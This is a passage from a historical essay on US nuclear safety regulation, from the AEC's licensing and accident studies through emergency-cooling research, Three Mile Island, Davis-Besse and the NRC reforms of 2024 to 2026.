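The justices left it to the AEC to judge whether the reactor was safe. Archibald Cox, who argued the government's case, accepted in a letter to Anderson that the agency could make mistakes "which no one else can correct", but he still thought it less likely than a court to misjudge a reactor.

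The AEC licensed the reactor to operate in 1963 and never had to show that it could refuse a finished plant. The license does not prove that Douglas was right about momentum, since the AEC would also have licensed a reactor it honestly judged safe.

On 5 October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and some of the fuel melted. Engineers had added the plate to protect the reactor vessel in case fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radioactivity escaped. The reactor ran again in 1970 and closed permanently in 1972.

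Brooks had predicted almost exactly this kind of surprise. The AEC's staff had predicted in 1956 that there would be gaps in what engineers knew, but that the containment building would almost certainly keep the public safe. That prediction also held up, but the reactor was running far below full power at the time, so the accident was an easy test of the building.

### The cost of a bad accident

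The AEC also had to say how bad an accident could be, because companies would not build reactors without insurance. Private insurers would cover $60 million per reactor, more than any other American industry could get but probably too little for a disaster. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that his company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped.

While Congress considered the problem, the AEC published WASH-740, a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory. WASH-740 described an accident at a reactor about 30 miles from a large city, assuming that every safeguard failed and half of the radioactive material in the core escaped. In the worst case, it estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. It called such an accident extremely unlikely, but there was too little experience with reactors to calculate the probability.

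In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability for one accident to $560 million. This limit was 8% of the worst property damage estimated in WASH-740. Walker and Wellock report that Anderson chose the government's share rather arbitrarily, to avoid giving the industry a "blank check". The Act allowed Congress to pay more but did not require it to, so victims had no guarantee of compensation above the limit.

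The Act gave victims a more reliable source of compensation than a bankrupt utility would have been. It also removed much of the financial risk that might have made companies more careful about where and how they built.

Anderson used the same bill to reform licensing after the Fermi affair. The bill made the safeguards committee a permanent body under the law, required the AEC to publish its reports on reactor applications, and required a public hearing on every application. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance.

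In 1964, with the Act due to expire in 1967, Brookhaven began to update its study. Reactors had become much larger and contained far more radioactive material. Under the old assumptions, the estimated death toll in the worst case rose to as many as 45,000. The researchers also could not show that such an accident was impossible.

The AEC told the Joint Committee in general terms that damage could be considerably greater than the 1957 estimate, but did not publish the new work. Its officials feared that opponents would quote the death toll and leave out how unlikely the AEC thought the accident was. The fear was realistic, because people had used the 1957 study that way. Officials could still have published the assumptions and argued for their own view of the odds. Congress extended the Act in 1965 without a public debate over the new figures, and when the papers came out in 1973, many people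 reasonably wondered what else the agency had withheld.

### The case for the AEC

In the 1950s, almost everyone in America who understood reactors worked for the AEC, its contractors or the companies it was helping. When Anderson asked the Joint Committee's staff in 1956 whether to split the agency, they advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to recruit qualified people. They were probably right at the time. But the shortage of independent experts also made the AEC harder to check, as the unions had discovered.

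The AEC also restricted the industry. It adopted an informal rule against reactors in the middle of cities. When scientific bodies lowered their recommended radiation limits in the late 1950s, it promptly lowered its own. By the late 1960s utilities were complaining bitterly about its licensing, which one executive compared to the Spanish Inquisition.

The safety record was also good. In the early years, McCullough, Mills and Teller wrote in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* that there had been "essentially no reactor accidents leading to serious consequences". An accident at an experimental Army reactor in Idaho killed three operators in 1961, but no commercial plant accident in the AEC's time is known to have killed a member of the public.

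That good record covers only the few hundred reactor-years that American power plants had run by 1974 (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). If the true rate of disasters had been one in every 200 reactor-years, there would still have been more than a one-in-three chance of no disaster in the first 200. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have had a disaster every two years on average. The record rules out very dangerous reactors, but it is too short to show that the AEC had made them safe enough.

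In the most convincing account of what went wrong, Walker and Wellock write that the AEC thought promotion was more urgent than safety, though not more important. Its officials found it much easier to believe that engineers would solve a safety problem in time than that utilities would build reactors without encouragement.

In the early years, the industry was hesitant, and much of the pressure to develop nuclear power came from Congress and the AEC's own leaders. At least in that period, the AEC did not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture. An agency can favour an industry because its own success depends on that industry, even if no company asks it to.

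### Calvert Cliffs and the split

By 1971 the courts were less willing to defer to the AEC. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to weigh environmental harm in their decisions. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) noted that until shortly before then the AEC had looked only at radiation, although nuclear plants also discharge large amounts of warm water into rivers and bays. The AEC's new rules made its staff consider other environmental effects, but its hearing boards could ignore those effects if nobody raised an objection. The AEC also planned to rely on other agencies' standards for matters such as water pollution.

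Opponents of a plant on Chesapeake Bay challenged these rules and won in July 1971. In the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright held that courts could make agencies follow the new law's procedures. He wrote that the AEC had to weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental harm itself, and could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for others to object. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) called the ruling a "sweeping rejection" of the AEC's efforts to comply.

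The ruling forced the AEC to slow down licensing while utilities and the Joint Committee were pressing it to license plants faster. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, chose not to appeal. In the autumn he told an industry meeting that it was not the AEC's job to solve the industry's problems. This change of tone did not repair the agency's reputation, which a dispute over emergency cooling systems was damaging further.

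Congress separated the two jobs in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Safety and licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while weapons and reactor development went to the Energy Research and Development Administration. Critics wanted a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth. Many in the industry also supported the split because they hoped a separate regulator would issue licences faster. After the oil crisis of 1973, the White House wanted an agency that could concentrate on new sources of energy. The Joint Committee kept its double role until Congress abolished it in 1977.

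## What happened when reactors grew faster than the research on their safety?

In December 1962 a group of utilities ordered a 550-megawatt reactor for Haddam Neck, Connecticut, more than twice the size of any then running. Less than four years later the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, announced two reactors of 1,065 megawatts each. The safety evidence for these reactors came from much smaller plants. Nobody knew from experience whether a large reactor's emergency systems would work, and researchers did not test such a system on a nuclear core until 1978.

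### From 200 megawatts to 1,000

The table gives the electrical output of some leading plants, by the year of the contract or announcement (for Indian Point II, the year of the AEC's main review). According to Walker, designers had operating experience only with plants of about 200 megawatts or less. The last column compares each plant's output with that figure.

| Year | Plant | Megawatts | Multiple of 200 MW |
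|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Dresden I, Illinois | 180 | 0.9 |
| 1962 | Haddam Neck, Connecticut | 550 | 2.8 |
| 1963 | Oyster Creek, New Jersey | 515 | 2.6 |
| 1965 | Dresden II, Illinois | 715 | 3.6 |
| 1966 | Indian Point II, New York | 916 | 4.6 |
| 1966 | Browns Ferry, Alabama (two reactors) | 1,065 each | 5.3 |

Orders from American utilities also rose, from seven reactors in 1965 to twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967, before falling to seventeen in 1968. Oyster Creek began commercial operation only in 1969. While its owners were building it, the AEC issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts.

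Utilities built such large plants mainly to save money. A nuclear plant was expensive to build and cheap to fuel, and one large plant needed fewer foundations, control rooms and auxiliary machines than several small ones. Demand for electricity was doubling about every ten years, and utilities had begun to share power, so a company could build a plant larger than its own customers needed. Manufacturers had also been scaling up coal plants since the early 1950s without waiting to see how the previous size performed, and this had seemed to work.

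General Electric offered to build the entire Oyster Creek plant for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to start a market. Westinghouse competed with similar offers, and over the next three years the two companies sold twelve plants at fixed prices, losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Philip Sporn, a former president of the American Electric Power Service Corporation, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that General Electric had based its price on extrapolation rather than experience.

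By the late 1960s, large new coal plants were running poorly, which was a reason to be cautious about scaling up reactors. One utility executive said his company had hoped its huge new coal units would run like the old ones, and added, "They sure as hell don't." Even the Joint Committee, which usually wanted more reactors sooner, worried about how sharply reactor size was increasing.

### Why size changed the danger

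A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Control rods can stop the splitting in seconds, but the fragments of atoms already split keep decaying and giving off heat, and operators cannot stop this decay. The decay heat is about 7% of full power at the moment of shutdown and then falls.

Oyster Creek produced 1,600 megawatts of heat to make 515 megawatts of electricity, so it would have had about 110 megawatts of decay heat at shutdown. At the same ratio, a 200-megawatt plant would have had about 43 megawatts and each Browns Ferry reactor about 230.

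With no history of serious accidents to learn from, the AEC's regulators imagined the worst accident that might realistically happen and asked designers to prove that the public would still be safe. They called this the design basis accident, according to a *Book Review* of Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*. For reactors cooled by ordinary water, the most worrying case was a complete break in the largest cooling pipe. The water would escape, and the decay heat could melt the core unless emergency pumps quickly replaced the water.

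Experts trusted a small reactor's containment building to hold the radioactive material even if the core melted. They lost that confidence as reactors grew, because larger cores gave off more decay heat and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment in proportion. Molten fuel might burn through the steel vessel around the core and then through the concrete floor into the ground. Engineers called this the "China syndrome" because the fuel would be moving down, in the supposed direction of China. The molten fuel might also cause an explosion that broke the building open.

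Suppose, with invented numbers, that a core melts once in 10,000 years of operation and that the containment fails one time in a hundred for unrelated reasons. A large release then happens once in a million years. But if a melted core itself destroys the containment, the same building is no longer a separate barrier, and a large release happens once in 10,000 years.

Okrent (1978), a nuclear physicist who sat on the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, searched the records for when somebody noticed that a melted core could break the containment. In November 1965 the committee still treated the two as unrelated events, according to its minutes. By June 1966 a subcommittee was discussing what a large mass of molten fuel would do to the building.

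### The letter that the committee did not send

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had first worried about the steel reactor vessel. In *Reactor Pressure Vessels* (1965), its chairman told Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, that a sudden rupture was very unlikely. He still asked for better inspections and for designs that could cope with a rupture, because reactors were growing in number, size and power level and moving closer to cities.

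Manufacturers were annoyed, and one industry representative complained that the committee should have to justify its questions, since companies always had to prove their answers. The AEC still wrote stricter rules for making and inspecting vessels. By 1968 the committee was satisfied with those rules, but saw much less progress on designs that could survive a rupture.

In June 1966 the committee asked what would happen if the core melted at Dresden III or Indian Point II. Neither the utilities nor the manufacturers had a satisfactory answer. General Electric agreed to add another emergency cooling system. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel but did not rely on it as a proven safeguard.

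The committee decided to approve both plants with better emergency cooling and to write to the AEC about its misgivings. In the draft letter, it urged a vigorous research programme to find, within two years, ways for a reactor to withstand a melted core even if the emergency cooling failed. On 8 September the commissioners asked the committee to hold the letter back. Seaborg feared it would harm the industry and offered a task force instead. Some members protested that they had approved the plants on the understanding that the letter would go out, but the committee agreed to hold it back.

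The AEC's regulatory staff had a reasonable technical argument. They thought the accident very unlikely and believed it was better to make emergency cooling reliable than to plan for its failure. But they also had to weigh the committee's advice against the agency's other duty, to develop nuclear power, and the boom in reactor orders had just begun.

### The Ergen report

William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, led the task force. Six of its other members came from industry and five from laboratories and institutes that the AEC funded. The AEC wanted a report in about two months. It published one in October 1967, a year after the group began.

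Ergen's group concluded that if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, no one could be certain the containment would hold. Molten fuel might get through it within a few hours or days. This was the first official public admission of the problem. The group also concluded that existing emergency cooling systems were reliable enough, provided engineers designed them properly. It based this second conclusion on small laboratory experiments, and Ergen and a minority of the group thought many of the conclusions were "judgments rather than solid fact". They considered publishing a dissent but dropped the idea when the others agreed to change the text.

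The AEC's press release gave none of the findings. The agency also withdrew the report's serial number, which made copies harder to get.

Safety now depended on emergency cooling, because the last barrier might fail along with the core. Idaho National Laboratory, which ran much of the research, acknowledges in its history that nobody had tested a loss of coolant in a large reactor. In E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate*, Wellock says that worries about the China syndrome "consumed the agency" for years. Walker's account suggests that they preoccupied the advisers and some of the staff, but that the commissioners were more interested in other things.

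### Waiting for LOFT

In the early 1960s the AEC had planned a test for this kind of accident. LOFT, short for Loss-of-Fluid Test, was to be a small working reactor in Idaho with a heat output of 50 megawatts. Researchers would drain its cooling water and let the core melt. In 1963 the AEC hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965.

| When the AEC or its contractor made the forecast | Expected date of the main nuclear test |
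|---|---|
| January 1964 | By winter 1968 |
| July 1965 | April 1969 |
| 1967 | May to December 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual first test | December 1978 |

At each forecast, the test was about four years away.

After the Ergen group began its work, the AEC changed the purpose of LOFT from watching a core melt to finding out whether emergency cooling could prevent a meltdown. The new question was more useful, but engineers had to redesign the equipment, and construction almost stopped for two years. The AEC also insisted on strict quality standards so that a faulty part could not spoil the results. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, objected that the standards were a waste of time for a reactor built to have an accident. The AEC was already complaining that Phillips managed the project badly.

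The AEC's spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors also fell, from more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million a year from 1968 to 1971. The government was cutting budgets to pay for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and the AEC moved some of what remained to the fast breeder reactor, its favourite project. Budget officials asked why safety research should cost more when the AEC was already licensing reactors it had judged safe.

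Manufacturers largely agreed with the budget officials. They thought their designs had ample safety margins, that the research focused on far-fetched accidents, and that results came too late to use. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry panel on the research, argued that large pipes do not snap cleanly in two. The safeguards committee also complained about delays, but it wanted more research and wanted it sooner.

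### A core nine inches long

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four tests on a model of a reactor's cooling system. The model's core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and they heated it with electricity. They let the water escape and then pumped in emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had caused the simulated accident.

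These tests did not show that emergency cooling would fail in a real reactor. The model had a single loop of pipe, whereas a commercial plant had two to four, so water in a real plant had other ways to reach the core. Other experiments had turned out as predicted. The researchers were worried because their calculations had not predicted this result. Engineers depended on similar calculations to show that large reactors were safe, because they had no results from a full-size test.

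Experiments at Oak Ridge raised doubts about the fuel as well. The uranium sat in thin zirconium tubes called cladding, and water had to flow between them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1967) had told the AEC that researchers studying cooling paid too little attention to what happened when fuel deformed. In 1971, the Oak Ridge researchers reported that overheated tubes might swell by more than 100%, enough to obstruct the water. Industry tests had put the limit at 60%. At Oak Ridge, cladding also became brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit or 35 minutes at 1,950, although manufacturers believed it would survive up to 2,700.

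Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, gave the problem to a group of senior staff led by Stephen Hanauer. Hanauer soon learned that the Idaho researchers had taken the model apart to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve people doing supporting research for LOFT were about to lose their jobs, and Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

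The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and did not even tell the Joint Committee until two committee members heard about them on a visit to Idaho. The *Washington Post* put the story on its front page on 26 May 1971. President Nixon's science adviser wrote to Seaborg that the case raised doubts about the AEC's whole safety research programme. Seaborg then asked the budget office for emergency money and got $2 million.

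### Rules before evidence

On 19 June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, although Hanauer's group had not finished its work. Owners had to show by calculation that after a loss of coolant the cladding would stay below 2,300 degrees, that it would cool before it became brittle, and that no more than 1% of it would react with steam or water. They also had to assume the loss of all emergency water injected while the pipe was still emptying, which was between a quarter and a third of the supply.

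These rules meant that several plants would have to reduce power, by an estimated 7 or 8% at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida. This was a sensible way to improve safety while knowledge was poor, since a reactor running at lower power has less decay heat. But Walker concludes that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It had more than fifty applications under review, some regions were short of electricity, and the Joint Committee was about to hold hearings on licensing delays.

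The AEC did not settle the argument. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics outside the government, called for a halt to new operating licences. William Cottrell, who ran the safety programme at Oak Ridge, told the AEC that 2,300 degrees might not always be low enough to keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Hanauer's own group disagreed about whether the computer programs were reliable. In December the board deciding on Indian Point II said it did not know enough to license the plant.

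The AEC opened a public hearing on the criteria in January 1972. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) reports that the AEC appointed its own employees to the board that took the evidence. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities, and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. Daniel Ford led much of the questioning for the citizens' groups. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* recounts that he was in his twenties and had studied economics, not engineering.

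Ford's best evidence came from inside the AEC. Two members of its regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, testified that the calculations were not good enough to support the criteria, and researchers from the national laboratories expressed similar doubts. At the Fermi hearing in the 1950s, no atomic expert had testified voluntarily for the unions. This time critics could question the agency's own experts in public, so the AEC could no longer present the dispute as one between experts and laypeople.

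In December 1973 the AEC announced final criteria that lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 degrees and capped how much of the cladding's thickness could oxidise at any point. The critics had won a stricter rule, but not the halt to licensing they wanted, and the rule still relied on calculation. At the California Institute of Technology, Finlayson independently reviewed the testimony in *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness for light water nuclear power reactors*. In 1975 Physics Today published the summary of a report by a group of physicists who had also studied light water reactors. They recommended a "greatly expanded" research programme to reduce the remaining uncertainties.

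### What LOFT found

The LOFT reactor's first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core took place in December 1978, after Congress had split up the AEC. The emergency water reached the core, and the cladding stayed far below 2,200 degrees. Later tests were also reassuring. The fear that the water would bypass the core, as it had in the small model, had been exaggerated, and the official calculations had been conservative. Walker writes that the cooling problems eventually proved resolvable.

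The AEC's engineers had mostly been right about emergency cooling, but that does not justify the decision to license reactors first and test later, because nobody could have known this in 1966 or even in 1971. The regulators were relying on engineering judgment about reactors several times larger than any they had seen operate, and the same kind of judgment had failed to predict the Idaho results.

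LOFT also produced only about one sixty-fifth of the heat of a Browns Ferry reactor, so researchers still needed calculations to apply its results to large plants. It came from a research programme built around the sudden break of a large pipe, but the accident that melted part of a commercial core at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with a minor fault and a valve that stuck open. Rockwell had been right that researchers were concentrating on an unlikely accident, but that was a reason to study other accidents rather than do less research.

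### How many doublings?

Dividing the correction lag by the time reactor size took to double gives the number of doublings that would fit within the lag. The calculation that follows uses this ratio to illustrate, not measure, how far reactors could get ahead of the evidence.

Between 1956 and 1966, the size of leading reactor orders rose from 180 to 1,065 megawatts, doubling about every 3.9 years on average. The shorter period from Haddam Neck to Browns Ferry gives nearly the same doubling time. The safeguards committee raised the core-melt problem in June 1966, and LOFT produced its first nuclear result twelve and a half years later.

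12.5 years ÷ 3.9 years per doubling ≈ 3.2 doublings

American reactors levelled off at roughly 1,300 megawatts, about a third of a doubling above Browns Ferry. If they had kept growing at their earlier pace, utilities would have been ordering plants of nearly 10,000 megawatts by the time the evidence arrived. The ratio therefore describes what would have happened if growth had been steady, which it seldom is for long.

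The number of doublings also depends on what counts as a remedy. It is 1.9 if we count to the final criteria of 1973 instead, and 1.3 if we count to the interim criteria of 1971. Research gave regulators some useful results before 1978. Doubling a reactor's size also does not necessarily double its danger, and a reactor on order endangers nobody until it runs.

The number of reactors grew along with their size. Utilities ordered 48 more in 1967 and 1968, after the committee had raised its question, and most of them relied on emergency cooling that nobody had tested at anything like full size. Once reactors had stopped getting much bigger, the number of plants affected by the unanswered question was a better measure of the risk than their size.

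## Did a regulator with safety as its only task do better?

When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, it had no duty to promote nuclear power. But it took over the AEC's regulatory staff and rules, along with oversight of the reactors the AEC had licensed. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the discovery of a badly corroded reactor at Davis-Besse in 2002 later tested whether the new agency could correct dangers better than the old one. Since 2024, Congress and the White House have been pushing the NRC back towards helping the industry, because they think it became too cautious.

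### A warning that went nowhere

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. Water escaped and the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps. This did no serious harm because the reactor was at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve about 20 minutes later.

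Several people understood how bad this could have been. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, wrote that at full power it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official warned in January 1978 that operators might make the same mistake again. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority worked out why the water level was misleading, and his analysis reached the manufacturer, the NRC and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. An NRC inspector spent five months trying to interest his colleagues before he took his concerns directly to two commissioners. He met them a week before the accident at Three Mile Island, where nobody had told the operators about the problem.

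On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The emergency pumps started automatically and would have saved the core if left alone, but the operators saw the level in the pressurizer rising and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours. The water around much of the core boiled away, and the cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods.

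Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the radiation that escaped would cause fewer than ten cancer deaths, and possibly none, among the two million people living within 50 miles.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

Other investigators had blamed the operators. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but pointed out that their training was poor, their instructions were confusing and more than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes. It also blamed the NRC and the industry for a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised important safety problems and sometimes studied them, but nobody carried them through to a solution. After the 1977 incident, people had spotted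 the problem at least four times, but each time the warning got lost before anyone decided what to do about it.

The NRC had also kept the AEC's preoccupation with the sudden break of a large pipe. A study the AEC had commissioned showed in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely than large breaks and could do as much damage. The Kemeny Commission noted that, by the study's figures, Americans should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island within the 400 or so reactor-years their plants had already run.

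The agency's habits changed more slowly than its legal duty after the separation. One serving commissioner testified that the NRC was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The staff could label a problem "generic", meaning it affected many plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the safeguards committee asked for more study of possible accidents before Three Mile Island's second reactor began commercial operation. The staff called this a generic issue, and the reactor got its licence two years later.

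Three Mile Island shows that taking away the duty to promote was not enough, although four years may be too short to judge a new agency, particularly one with so many of the old staff. The Kemeny Commission called for fundamental changes at the NRC, above all in its attitudes. The NRC tightened its rules and set up an office to study what went wrong at operating plants, while the industry created its own inspection body.

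### The hole in the reactor head

The second test also took place at Davis-Besse. In March 2002 workers found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, called nozzles, and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to take the pressure and had begun to bulge.

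The corrosion had probably been going on for years. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the NRC's inspectors at the plant had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but had not realised what this might mean. The NRC considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. French regulators had dealt with the same kind of corrosion in the 1990s. The NRC knew about those cases and had concluded in 1994 that leaks could corrode the lid, but that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous. It then failed to make sure that anyone kept track of that time.

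In 1999 the NRC had also closed its office for studying operating experience, which had about 33 staff. The office had never singled out boric acid as a serious problem, so its closure is not a clear case of the NRC forgetting why it had created the office. The auditors found stronger evidence of forgetting in three earlier NRC reviews of trouble at other plants. All three had recommended better inspector training and information sharing, but the NRC had no system for checking whether such changes worked.

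### How much did the owner's costs matter?

The NRC could have found the hole a few weeks earlier. In August 2001, after inspectors found cracked nozzles elsewhere, it asked the owners of vulnerable plants to check theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant, and all the responsible officials signed off on it. But at the end of November the agency agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February.

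The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He noted that reducing unnecessary burdens on owners was one of the agency's official goals. He also thought the staff had begun to demand absolute proof of danger before shutting a plant.

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve (2003), called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He said the staff had considered costs only after agreeing unanimously that the delay was safe. The cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and the staff had not known about the corrosion. NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, thought the same cracks proved that the people who drafted the shutdown order had been right.

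Congressional auditors could not settle the argument about motives because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, but they could check the NRC's arithmetic. The staff had estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would break off and cause a leak. FirstEnergy supplied the other number, a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the core.

1/50 × 1/370 ≈ 1/18,500 per year

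NRC guidance on licence changes generally ruled out an added risk of more than 1 in 100,000 per year, and this estimate was more than five times that limit. For the seven weeks of the delay, the staff put the risk at 1 in 200,000, which was ten times the agency's limit for temporary exceptions. Officials said the delay was short and they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. The real risk was higher than the staff's estimate because the calculation had left out corrosion.

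Bell's claim about money is therefore unproven, but the NRC made a poor decision even by its own standards. The NRC was right that it should not be judged on a hole it didn't know about. But by its own estimate the risk was too high, and it took a year to publish its reasons for accepting that risk. Bell (2004) reported in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* that the staff had by then acknowledged an "institutional failure" in how the NRC oversaw the plant during its April 2000 shutdown.

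The NRC was still easier to correct than the AEC, which had hidden its worst accident estimates for eight years. At the NRC, an inspector general could publicly accuse his own agency of putting money before safety, and auditors could read its emails. This openness came too late to prevent the corrosion, but it helped force the NRC to require better inspections of reactor lids at every similar plant.

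### The case that the NRC became too cautious

Many supporters of nuclear power think separation did harm. Officials at a safety-only agency take the blame for an accident but get no credit for cheap electricity, or for the lives saved when a reactor replaces a coal plant, so they have a strong incentive to ask for another study. Jack Devanney, who advocates cheaper nuclear power, recalls asking Indonesian regulators to weigh the dangers of reactors against those of coal. One answered that coal was not his concern. Devanney concludes that a single agency should be responsible for both producing the power and deciding how safe it has to be.

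President Donald Trump made a similar argument in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the order, from 1954 to 1978 the government authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump also blamed the NRC's hourly fees, arguing that they reward slow reviews.

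These figures show that the United States nearly stopped building reactors, but not that the NRC was the cause. The 133 include reactors that the NRC authorised in its first few years, and its duties did not change in 1978. Even by the order's own account, the NRC has since authorised more reactors than the two that are running, so something other than a refused licence must have held up the rest.

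There were several other causes. Growth in demand for electricity slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973, so utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. Interest rates then rose, which hurt nuclear plants more than most because nearly all of their cost comes before they sell any power. New safety rules made this worse by forcing companies to redesign half-built plants while they were paying interest on the loans. All of this happened at about the same time, so we cannot work out how much was the NRC's fault just by counting reactors.

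There is better evidence of excessive caution in particular rules. After the two most recent reactors were built at Vogtle, in Georgia, the NRC acknowledged that some of the design changes it had required the builders to submit for approval "may not have been important to safety". But that is an argument for better rules, and we can't tell from it how much faster or cheaper construction would have been if the builders hadn't needed those approvals.

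Other critics have accused the NRC of the opposite fault. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (Project on Government Oversight, 1996) claimed that all 110 American reactors were running with significant safety problems that the NRC had not fixed or checked. This is a sweeping claim from an advocacy report, but both complaints can be true. The Kemeny Commission had warned in 1979 that the rules were so long and complicated that people treated compliance as if it were safety. An agency that makes this mistake can spend months on a harmless design change and still miss a hole in a reactor.

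Devanney is right that somebody should compare nuclear power with the alternatives. Congress can do that by deciding how much risk is acceptable and leaving the regulator to apply the limit, without giving the regulator a stake in how many reactors get built.

### From regulating to facilitating

Congress began the change of direction fairly gently, with a 2019 law that told the NRC to write an optional set of licensing rules for new kinds of reactor (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*, 2026). In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, it went further and told the NRC to regulate in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

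Trump's order moved this closer to a dual mandate. It says the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and it sets a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Unlike the AEC, the NRC does not develop reactors or help companies pay for them. But an official told to facilitate nuclear power will find it harder to justify saying no than one told only not to get in the way needlessly.

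### Changes that mainly affect speed

The order requires the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on continued operation of an old one within a year. Those deadlines are reasonable if the agency has enough staff and can still reject an application that is not ready. The new licensing rules, which Congress asked for in 2019 and the NRC finished in 2026, also mostly affect speed. The older rules suited water-cooled reactors and forced applicants with other designs to seek exemptions.

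On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a much larger rewrite. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes 553 pages with 17 sets of changes, on subjects from the choice of sites to the length of renewed licences. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and that he hoped to have a final version before the commissioners around the end of the year. Most of the changes would give companies simpler or more flexible ways to meet existing duties.

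One of them would save time but also make it harder for the NRC to demand changes to some designs once construction had started. Builders need some protection from officials who keep changing their minds. But engineers discover problems during construction, and Justice Douglas had warned in the Fermi case that a half-built reactor already has momentum behind it.

In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies reuse test results and analysis from reactors built under the Departments of Energy and Defense. Nieh had argued for the rule that spring, saying another agency might already have "done the heavy lifting", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). Reusing good data makes sense, but the NRC could come to rely too heavily on the Energy Department, which descends from the half of the AEC that developed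 reactors. The AEC's own regulators relied too heavily on that half.

FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that the NRC would stop checking for itself, and pointed out that some military data might be secret. In response, the NRC added a passage confirming that its safety standards had not changed and insisted that nothing in the rule let it skip an independent review, so on paper the rule affects only the speed of licensing. That is a stronger safeguard than the president's order, which told the NRC not to revisit risks that the Energy and Defense departments had already addressed. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC updates* (2026) reports that in January the NRC had also told its staff to observe those departments' projects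 as they went along.

### Changes that affect independence

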